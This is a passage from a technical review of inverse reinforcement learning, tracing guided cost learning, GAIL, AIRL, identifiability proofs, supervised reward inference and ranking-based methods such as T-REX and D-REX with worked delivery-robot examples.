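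Finally, the demonstrator had to be either close to optimal or wrong in the way the Boltzmann formula describes. Ng and Russell had already named suboptimal behaviour as an important open problem, according to The Gradient, and later proofs show how wrong the inferred reward can be when the assumption about the demonstrator is false. A demonstrator who is ideal for learning to rank behaviour is hard to find. For example, if a driver never crashes, the demonstrations don't show how bad a crash is, but if the driver crashes every twentieth trip, crashing seems only mildly bad.

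## From 2016 to 2018, neural rewards trained against the learner's own attempts

The early methods needed hand-made features and an environment small enough to solve again after every change to the reward. A task such as handling crockery with a robot arm meets neither condition. In 2016, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford avoided both requirements by computing the reward with a neural network and using the learner's own attempts in place of a calculation over all possible behaviour.

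### Guided cost learning

Maximum entropy IRL needs the normaliser $Z$, the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over every possible trajectory, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's return. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated $Z$ from a sample. If the learner's policy produces trajectory $\tau_j$ with probability $q(\tau_j)$, then $M$ trajectories give

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

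Dividing by $q$ corrects for the learner trying some trajectories more often than others. For example, with the learned returns of 0, −1.03 and −2.64 for the delivery robot's three routes, the true normaliser is $1 + 0.36 + 0.07 = 1.43$. If the learner picks routes evenly, a single trip gives an estimate of 3.00, 1.07 or 0.21, which is right only on average. If it picks them in the demonstrator's proportions of 70%, 25% and 5%, every trip gives 1.43. The estimate therefore improves as the learner gets better at the current reward, so the method trains both together:

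1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the sample.
2. Adjust the reward network to make the demonstrations more probable, using the sample to estimate $Z$.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, and repeat.

The learner never has to solve the whole task between reward updates, and it needs no model of the environment in advance.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot. People guided its arm through each of two tasks 25 to 30 times. One task was to place a dish gently in a rack. A reward function that the researchers had written by hand for this task had led the robot to crack a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup.

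| Task | Earlier sampling method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a dish | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The last column is the best test of the reward, and the result for pouring is poor. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned rewards explained the demonstrations only locally on complex tasks. They suggested users could keep the policy and discard the reward.

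The method also depended on human choices beyond the demonstrations. The researchers chose the network's inputs, such as the gripper's position and speed relative to the target. When they tried to learn from raw camera pixels instead, the attempt failed. They also penalised rewards that did not rise steadily during a demonstration, which assumes demonstrators make steady progress.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

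Another way to get a reward is to use the output of a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. Stanford University's lecture explains that a fixed classifier is not enough, because reinforcement learning tends to find situations that were absent from the classifier's training data and that it wrongly scores as good. The remedy is to keep adding the agent's own behaviour to the bad examples and retraining the classifier.

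Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used this approach to imitate demonstrators. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy produces behaviour instead of images:

1. Run the policy and record the pairs of states and actions.
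2. Train the discriminator $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, by minimising $$L(D) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$
3. Take a small step to improve the policy, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward, and repeat.

Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so their $D$ is high for the learner, but the procedure is the same.

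Ho and Ermon arrived at GAIL by asking what policy results from running IRL and then training an agent on the inferred reward. They proved that it is the policy whose visits to state-action pairs are closest to the demonstrator's, with some preference for randomness. A penalty on the reward function determines how closeness is measured. GAIL tries to match how often every state-action pair occurs, rather than just the totals of a few chosen features, as Abbeel and Ng had done.

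Ho and Ermon wanted only the policy, so they could skip the separate step of finding a reward. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that they therefore did not analyse the reward their method learns.

GAIL worked well as an imitation method. On most of the harder tasks in a set of nine simulated control problems, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. It matched the demonstrator on a humanoid locomotion task, where behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one arm-reaching task. The demonstrators were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on hand-written rewards, and GAIL needed about as much practice as that training had.

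### The log density ratio

To see what the discriminator learns, let $p$ be the frequency of a state-action pair in the demonstrations and $q$ its frequency in the learner's behaviour. The pair contributes $-p\log D - q\log(1-D)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p+q}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*} = \log\frac{p}{q}.$$

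The right-hand side is the log density ratio, which is positive for behaviour the demonstrator shows more often than the learner and negative for behaviour the learner shows more often. GAIL's reward is a different function of $D$, but it ranks behaviour in the same order.

The delivery robot example shows how this reward changes during training. We treat each route as a single action and assume the learner starts out equally likely to choose any route.

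| Route | Demonstrator's share | Learner at first | Log ratio | Learner later | Log ratio | Learner at the end | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 33% | 0.74 | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Long | 25% | 33% | −0.29 | 28% | −0.11 | 25% | 0 |
| Crash | 5% | 33% | −1.90 | 2% | 0.92 | 5% | 0 |

At first the reward ranks the three behaviours correctly. Later, the learner crashes on only 2% of trips, less often than the demonstrator, so crashing earns the highest reward. The reward pushes the learner towards the demonstrator's mix of behaviour, including the mistakes.

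Once the learner matches the demonstrator, $p = q$ and the ideal discriminator outputs one half for every route. All three routes then earn the same reward, so a new agent trained on the finished reward would have no reason to avoid crashing. GAIL's reward is useful during training because it keeps changing, but the ideal final version gives the same reward to everything they do.

The discriminator is no better for behaviour that appears in neither the demonstrations nor the learner's attempts. There $p$ and $q$ are both zero, so the loss doesn't constrain the discriminator's output, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

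In practice, discriminators don't usually settle at one half. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain that a discriminator can easily tell a clumsy learner from a demonstrator by their behaviour. As the learner improves, the remaining differences may be irrelevant, such as the lighting in camera images, and the discriminator starts to rely on them. It may then give successful behaviour a low reward.

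Xu and Denil object to treating all of the learner's attempts as bad examples, since some of them succeed. They treat the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and subtract from the loss the part expected to come from successes. This beat GAIL by a large margin on robot manipulation tasks, but it requires assuming what share of attempts succeed.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

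A change to the discriminator can preserve the information that GAIL loses. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noted that the learner's own probabilities $q$ are usually known, so the network does not have to estimate them. They put $q$ into the formula and trained only a function $f$:

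$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{e^{f(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

This discriminator is optimal when $e^{f} = p$, whatever the learner does. At the end of training, $D$ is still one half everywhere, but $f$ is $\log p$. For the three routes, $f$ equals −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00, which are the maximum entropy returns plus a constant. The paper proves that this training is equivalent to guided cost learning, so it shares maximum entropy IRL's trouble with inattentive demonstrators.

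Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that comparing whole trajectories worked badly in practice. Their method, AIRL, compares single steps and replaces $q(\tau)$ with the policy's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The best $f$ is then the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of choosing each action. Used as a reward, this encourages an agent to copy the demonstrator's actions even if they no longer achieve anything. So Fu and colleagues split it:

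$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They are meant to absorb the part of $f$ that reflects where actions lead in this particular environment, so that $g$ can be used as a reward in other environments.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, with true rewards of 0 and 1, and two buttons, one leading to A and one to B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator presses the B button 71% of the time. In either state, $f$ is therefore $\log 0.71 = -0.34$ for the B button and $\log 0.29 = -1.24$ for the A button. If someone swaps the buttons' wires, an agent trained on $f$ will keep pressing the old B button and spend its time in A.

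The split recovers the true reward in two steps:

- The buttons differ in $f$ by 0.9. Only $\gamma h(s')$ depends on the next state, so $0.9\,(h(B) - h(A)) = 0.9$, and $h(B) - h(A) = 1$.
- Each button has the same $f$ in both states, so $g - h$ must also be the same in both. Therefore $g(B) - g(A) = 1$, which is the true difference.

After the swap, $g$ still rewards being in B, so a newly trained agent learns to press the other button.

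Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant under several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- A chain of links connects all the states, where two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.
- The demonstrator behaves as the maximum entropy model assumes, and training finds the best possible $f$.

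The last condition rules out a demonstrator who never errs. If the demonstrator always pressed the B button, the logarithm for the A button would be minus infinity. The documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* for the open-source library imitation therefore requires a demonstrator whose choice of actions is somewhat random.

The leftover constant is harmless when all runs last equally long, but when an agent can end a run early, a positive constant favours continuing and a negative one favours stopping.

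### Transfer tests

To test whether $g$ works in a changed environment, Fu and colleagues moved the wall in a simulated maze, so the agent had to go round the other side. They also shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to run forwards. They then trained new policies on the rewards learned in the original environments. For GAIL, they transferred the policy itself, without retraining.

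| What they transferred | Moved wall | Disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |

In the maze, an agent trained on the state-only reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. On the ant, it earned 41% as much and learned a new way to crawl with its hind legs, while the alternatives failed to move forward at all. The comparison between the two AIRL rewards is the most informative, because the same method produced both, and new policies were trained on each.

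State-only rewards can perform worse when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with state-only rewards and 1,840 with rewards that could also depend on actions. A state-only reward also cannot directly penalise an action, such as using too much force.

Fu and colleagues also note that AIRL's reward is trained against the current policy and can lose the signal it gave earlier ones. This makes the final reward hard to use for training a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by keeping the learner's attempts from the previous 20 rounds as bad examples.

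In a transfer test from May 2026, AIRL scored only 6 on a normalised scale, while a newer method, TRIRL, scored 96, according to Wizwand's benchmark listing *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*. The mazes may differ, but AIRL's success in the original maze evidently doesn't carry over to every similar test.

All of these tests measure how well an agent does after training on the reward. A reward can pass them and still be wrong about the difference between mediocre and terrible behaviour. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) give some evidence of this in *Aux-AIRL*, where they ran AIRL on poor demonstrations, fitted a new reward to its scores, and compared that reward with the true one. Over three runs the correlations were 0.82 to 0.94 on a hopping task but only 0.09 to 0.60 on Half-Cheetah. This is a hard test because AIRL assumes good demonstrations, but a designer without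 the true reward could not have known which task had the less accurate reward.

### Adversarial methods in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still a standard approach to imitation. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) treat it as one of the two main ways to learn from recorded states and actions, alongside behavioural cloning. They list practical problems including unstable training and the need for a lot of practice. For instance, GAIL's reward rises from 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9 to 6.9 when $D$ is 0.999, so an overconfident discriminator can cause sudden jumps in the policy. One recent method caps the reward. Another, D2-Imitation, stops updating the discriminator before the policy starts to learn and gives each step a reward of 1 or 0, which is more stable but leaves only two grades of behaviour at each step.

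*A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) reports that adversarial imitation has succeeded in picking up objects and assembling parts. It also says the method resolves the ambiguity of IRL, which is too strong a claim. Matching the demonstrator determines the learner's behaviour but not the reward, and Gammelli and colleagues still describe IRL as ill-posed in 2026.

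Theoretical work continues in papers such as *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026). The approach has also spread to language models. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) traces the idea back to GAIL and AIRL and describes RARO, a system in which one model both writes answers and learns to tell its own answers from reference answers.

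The main input is still expert demonstrations, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for IRL. Neural networks removed much of the work of describing a task, but someone must still choose whose behaviour the learner should match, and the discriminator cannot distinguish the demonstrator's skill from their bad habits.

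## From 2016 to 2025, proofs of what behaviour cannot reveal

More recordings or a larger network will not, by themselves, separate a demonstrator's skill from their bad habits. Between 2016 and 2025, several groups worked out what an observer could learn about a demonstrator's reward from unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity that remains is only a choice of units. Observing the demonstrator in other environments can resolve some of the rest, but an observer who doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is cannot determine the reward from any amount of behaviour.

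### Changing the units and changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends only on the state. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with those states. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh proved that no other change to the rewards has this property. They called this ambiguity representational. They also classed the constant reward as representational, because no experiment can exclude it, so the observer has to assume that the agent's reward is not constant.

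They called the remaining ambiguity experimental because it comes from observing too few environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on some of those paths, is rewarding too. The experimenter can move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent then goes to y, the observer learns that y has a reward and something about its size.

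An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely can find the whole reward, up to units. For the delivery robot's three routes, with true returns of 10, 6 and −10, the procedure works like this:

1. Offer the demonstrator choices between pairs of outcomes. These show that the short route is the best and the crash the worst.
2. Offer the long route against a gamble between the best and the worst outcome. If the gamble has a 50% chance of a crash, it is worth 0 on average, so the demonstrator takes the long route. At 25% the gamble is worth 5, and the demonstrator still takes the long route. At 12.5% it is worth 7.5, and the demonstrator gambles.
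3. Keep halving the interval. The answers converge on 20%, where both options are worth 6.

The long route is therefore 80% of the way up from the crash to the short route, and ranking all mixtures of routes requires knowing this spacing. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. About 20 would be enough for 100 states and a precision of 1%.

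No one would run an experiment that gave a driver a one-in-eight chance of a crash, so Amin and Singh also considered experimenters with a limited choice of environments, such as mazes in which they can only move walls. In their 10 by 10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried gave an error above 5 on at least one square. They therefore choose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible in the worst case, and they proved that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. Identifying the reward fully may not be necessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward transfers to new environments if the training environments differ enough, meaning formally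 that their transition matrices are linearly independent.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally in every environment. A driver who accepts the gamble at 25% may like the short route more than the observer thought, or may be bad at judging probabilities.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that people act optimally. They described a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assumed that the observer knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation adds nothing.

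Their first theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward will do. The behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. In probabilistic terms,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and the left-hand side has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Earlier IRL methods supplied it by assumption, usually by giving all the probability to an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

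Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they showed that whatever an agent does, some compatible reward gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the long route. Its regret is 4 under the true returns and 16 under the reversed returns of −10, −6 and 10. For any route, the two regrets add up to 20, the difference in return between the best and worst routes, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

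### Three useless explanations that are very simple

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. They constructed three compatible pairs that are almost as simple as any pair can be, but whose rewards are useless.

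Suppose the demonstrator takes the short route on clear days and the long route when the short one is closed, but drives too fast in fog and crashes. The first row of the table shows the explanation most people would give. The next three rows show Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, and the last row reverses both parts of the sensible pair.

| Planner | Reward | What an agent trained on the reward does |
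|---|---|---|
| Picks the best open route, but crashes in fog | 10 for short, 6 for long, −10 for a crash | Takes the short route, or the long one if it must, and avoids crashing |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does in that situation, 0 otherwise | Copies the demonstrator, including the crash in fog |
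| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does in that situation, 0 otherwise | Anything the demonstrator would not do, which may mean crashing on a clear day |
| Picks the worst open route, but crashes in fog | −10 for short, −6 for long, 10 for a crash | Crashes every time |

All five pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three degenerate pairs each consist of that program plus a line or two of code, so their complexity is within a small constant of the minimum.

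The sensible pair probably needs more, because it has to specify how far each decision falls short of the person's own goals, and human biases are detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements. A sensible pair must specify answers to all these questions, which the policy doesn't determine.

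The reversed pair differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs, so the two are always nearly equal in complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

### How well the argument holds up

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as taking a maximum or flipping a sign add at most a small number $c$ to the length. They admit that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since taking a maximum needs only a loop and a comparison. Designing a language to favour the sensible pair would also be of little practical use, because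 the designer would have to know that pair already.

The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Human biases are complicated, but so is the human policy, which the degenerate pairs contain. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour stores what the person wants and plans badly, the sensible pair is as simple as any, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer. Nobody has shown that this is false. Even if it is true, simplicity would not rule out the reversed reward, because a program that stores the negated reward and minimises it is as long as one that stores the reward and maximises it.

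Other measures of simplicity do no better. Adding running time to program length does not rule out the zero-reward pair, because that pair runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but allows pairs that combine them, using one in half of all situations and another in the rest.

Looking at a person's internal reasoning might help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may be calling because she wants the money and the odds favour her, or because she wants Bob to win so that he will like her, and his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. The call is rational under both rewards, although they are exact opposites.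 An observer could tell which reward she has by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if the observer already knew which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### Modest assumptions about the planner

The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions, but weak assumptions can be enough in practice. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) learned the demonstrator's biases from data by training a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and also that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks. In the first case, training starts from an optimal planner and adjusts it. In the second, the observer learns the planner from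 the tasks with known rewards.

They tested this on 14 by 14 grids with 12 simulated demonstrators. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks, and half also made random errors. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal agent earned when it used the inferred reward.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
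|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Close to optimal, with biases learned from data | 86.4% |
| Same planner as in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Same planner in all tasks, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The method in that row was also the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 62% to 64% for the methods in the two rows above it. Its planner and reward together explained the behaviour very well, but the reward on its own was worthless. An engineer who chose the method that best predicted the demonstrator would therefore get the worst reward.

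Learning the planner also hurt performance, because the neural network planned imperfectly. When an exact optimal planner replaced the network, the inferred reward earned 98% if the demonstrator was optimal, but only 9% if the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests assuming that people make good use of their limited time and attention, which would give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. This is more plausible than assuming perfect rationality, and it might exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought them extremely difficult to apply. Any assumption the designer chooses is a judgement about people that the recordings can't confirm, as is a declared limit on each demonstrator's regret.

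### What a known planner leaves open

Even if the designer models the planner exactly and has unlimited data from one environment, some changes to the reward do not affect the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes these are for demonstrations and, for comparison, for judgements about which of two trajectories is better.

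| Data | Changes to the reward that leave no trace |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, including all equally good actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential-based shaping, and shifting reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and any change to moves the agent can never reach |
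| Comparisons of pieces of trajectories, with Boltzmann errors | Only changes to impossible moves |
| Comparisons of pieces of trajectories, without errors | Rescaling, changes to impossible moves and, in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and the rewards of single moves in order |

Even unlimited data from an optimal demonstrator cannot show whether the long route is better than the crash. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy does, in theory, reveal the complete ranking of policies in that environment, because any change to the reward that leaves the demonstrator's policy the same also leaves the ranking the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the result for rewards that depend only on the state and action goes back to work in econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

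In the last two rows, comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them, because the frequency of errors shows how large a difference in reward is. Suppose a judge compares a single move with doing nothing, and errs as the Boltzmann formula predicts with $\beta = 1$. If the judge prefers the move 88% of the time, the move's reward is $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. A judge who never errs reveals only that the reward is positive. For the three routes, error-free comparisons give the right order but not the gaps between their rewards, so a reward function that fits the comparisons can still misrank mixtures of routes.

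### When hidden changes do harm

If the agent will work in the same environment, most of this ambiguity doesn't matter, because every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they can be too coarse to identify those policies when outcomes are random. In a new environment, some of the differences between rewards that the data can't reveal become dangerous.

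Suppose a road leads to a delivery 90% of the time and to a crash 10% of the time, and the true rewards are 10 and −10. The road's expected reward is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. A learned reward of 0 for the delivery and 80 for the crash also gives 8, so it fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices equally well. If ice raises the chance of a crash to 50%, the true expected reward falls to 0, but the learned one rises to 40, so an agent trained on it would look for icy roads. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen with any action whose outcome probabilities change, because moving reward between next states can give the action any expected reward in the new environment without affecting the fit in the old one.

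This depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't be moved between next states. But in a deterministic environment, such a reward can still contain shaping, and an action keeps its old bonus even after a change makes it lead somewhere else, as with the machine whose buttons were swapped.

These results also assume that the designer has the right model of the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exactly which errors in that model each method can tolerate, and concludes that nobody can realistically eliminate ambiguity or such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

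### Learning the link from examples

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid modelling the planner at all. They collect tasks in which they know both the reward and how demonstrators behave, and train a network to predict one from the other:

1. For each training task, collect some trajectories and a separate sample of states with their true rewards.
2. A first network turns the trajectories into a list of numbers that represents the task.
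3. A second network takes this list and a state, and predicts the state's reward.
4. Train both networks to minimise the squared error of the predictions.
5. For a new task, give the networks trajectories alone, and train an agent on the rewards they predict.

The trajectories don't have to be attempts at the task. For example, a person could point at an object, and the network could learn what pointing usually means.

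Schwarzer and colleagues proved that with enough data the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. An agent that is optimal for this average earns the highest expected return that anyone could achieve from the same behaviour. The proof has several conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are bounded and closed, in the mathematical sense of compact, and returns are bounded.
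- The true reward varies continuously from state to state.
- The networks' predictions vary smoothly enough, and some setting of the networks gives the right answer.
- Training finds the best possible setting.
- The sampled states cover the whole state space, and the new task and its trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data.

The theorem doesn't remove ambiguity. Suppose demonstrators always take the short route, and the long route is worth 6 and the crash −10 in half of the training tasks, with these values swapped in the other half. The network then predicts −2, the average, for both the long route and the crash. If crashes were instead bad in every training task, the network learns this from the reward labels and predicts that they are bad in the new task, even though the new demonstrator never crashed.

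In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. A score of 1 meant that it reached the goal, and 0 meant that it made no progress. On the pick-and-place task, Schwarzer and colleagues gave the method gestures in which the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. Agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, against 0.90 with the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored 0 or less, as expected of methods that imitate the gesture.

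The method needed many labels, especially for the harder task. The next table covers demonstrations in which the arm circled a wrong position.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The largest training set has 12.8 million labelled states. Labelling them took little effort because the simulator computed the rewards from a formula. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator and did at least as well as their version with known rewards.

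When the labelled states missed regions that the new agent could explore, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places, and the agent exploited it. Imitation learning usually protects against this by keeping the agent close to the demonstrations, but that doesn't work here because the demonstrations may be nothing like good behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent close to the labelled states, or labelling more states as the agent visits them.

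The demonstrators in these experiments were programs that made the same kinds of mistakes in training and testing. To apply the method to human demonstrators, researchers would need tasks in which people's true rewards are known, and would have to make sure that people behave the same way in tasks whose rewards nobody can write down.

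## From 2019 to 2026, rewards from imperfect demonstrators without human rankings

Supervised reward inference can learn that crashes are bad only if someone labelled crashes in earlier tasks. Ranking demonstrations takes less effort and provides similar information. If a person ranks several attempts, an algorithm can look for what separates the better ones from the worse ones. Since 2019, researchers have tried to produce the ranking automatically or to use weaker information instead.

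### T-REX and the pairwise loss

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, started from demonstrations that were all poor but came with a ranking. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better trajectories get higher totals. If $R(\tau)$ is the total for trajectory $\tau$, the modelled probability that $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

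$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. The loss is the sum of $-\log P$ over all ranked pairs. If the network gives two trajectories totals of 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being better. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the first trajectory is ranked higher and 1.31 if it is ranked lower.

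The formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to two trajectories instead of all possible ones, so the normaliser does not have to be estimated. Learning the reward becomes a standard classification problem, which needs neither a simulator nor the demonstrator's actions. A constant reward gives each of two equally long trajectories the same chance of being ranked higher, so it fits any strict ranking worse than a reward that gets the order right.

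A dozen demonstrations provide only 66 pairs. T-REX therefore cuts trajectories into short pieces and gives each piece its trajectory's rank. This yields thousands of pairs, though the ranks are sometimes wrong. On most of the Atari games tested, T-REX also paired two pieces only if the one from the better trajectory started no earlier than the one from the worse trajectory. This favours rewards that rise as a game goes on.

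With demonstrations ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and scored zero in the eighth, Hero. When crowd workers ranked the same demonstrations, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking attempts without human input. They recorded an agent while it learned a simulated robot task, and assumed that its later attempts were better than its earlier ones. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. However, the agent had improved by training on the true reward, so the order of its attempts carried information from a hand-written reward function.

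### D-REX, step by step

It is usually easier to make behaviour worse than to make it better. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, used this to create a ranking from unranked demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning to copy the demonstrator.
2. Choose a series of noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, the policy takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise does what the clone would do.
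3. Run the policy several times at each level. For the robot tasks there were 20 levels with 5 runs each, and for the Atari games 5 levels with 20 runs each.
4. Label every run as better than every run with more noise.
5. Fit a reward to these labels with the T-REX loss.
6. Train a new policy on the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions, each with one correct and one wrong turn. It takes the short route if it makes no wrong turns, takes the long route if it makes one, and crashes if it makes two. The demonstrator and the clone always take the short route. At 20% noise, the robot turns the wrong way at each junction 10% of the time, because half of its random turns are correct. At 100% noise, it turns the wrong way at each junction half the time.

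| Route | Share at 20% noise | Share at 100% noise | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 81% | 25% | 0 | 10 |
| Long | 18% | 50% | −2.20 | 6 |
| Crash | 1% | 25% | −4.39 | −10 |

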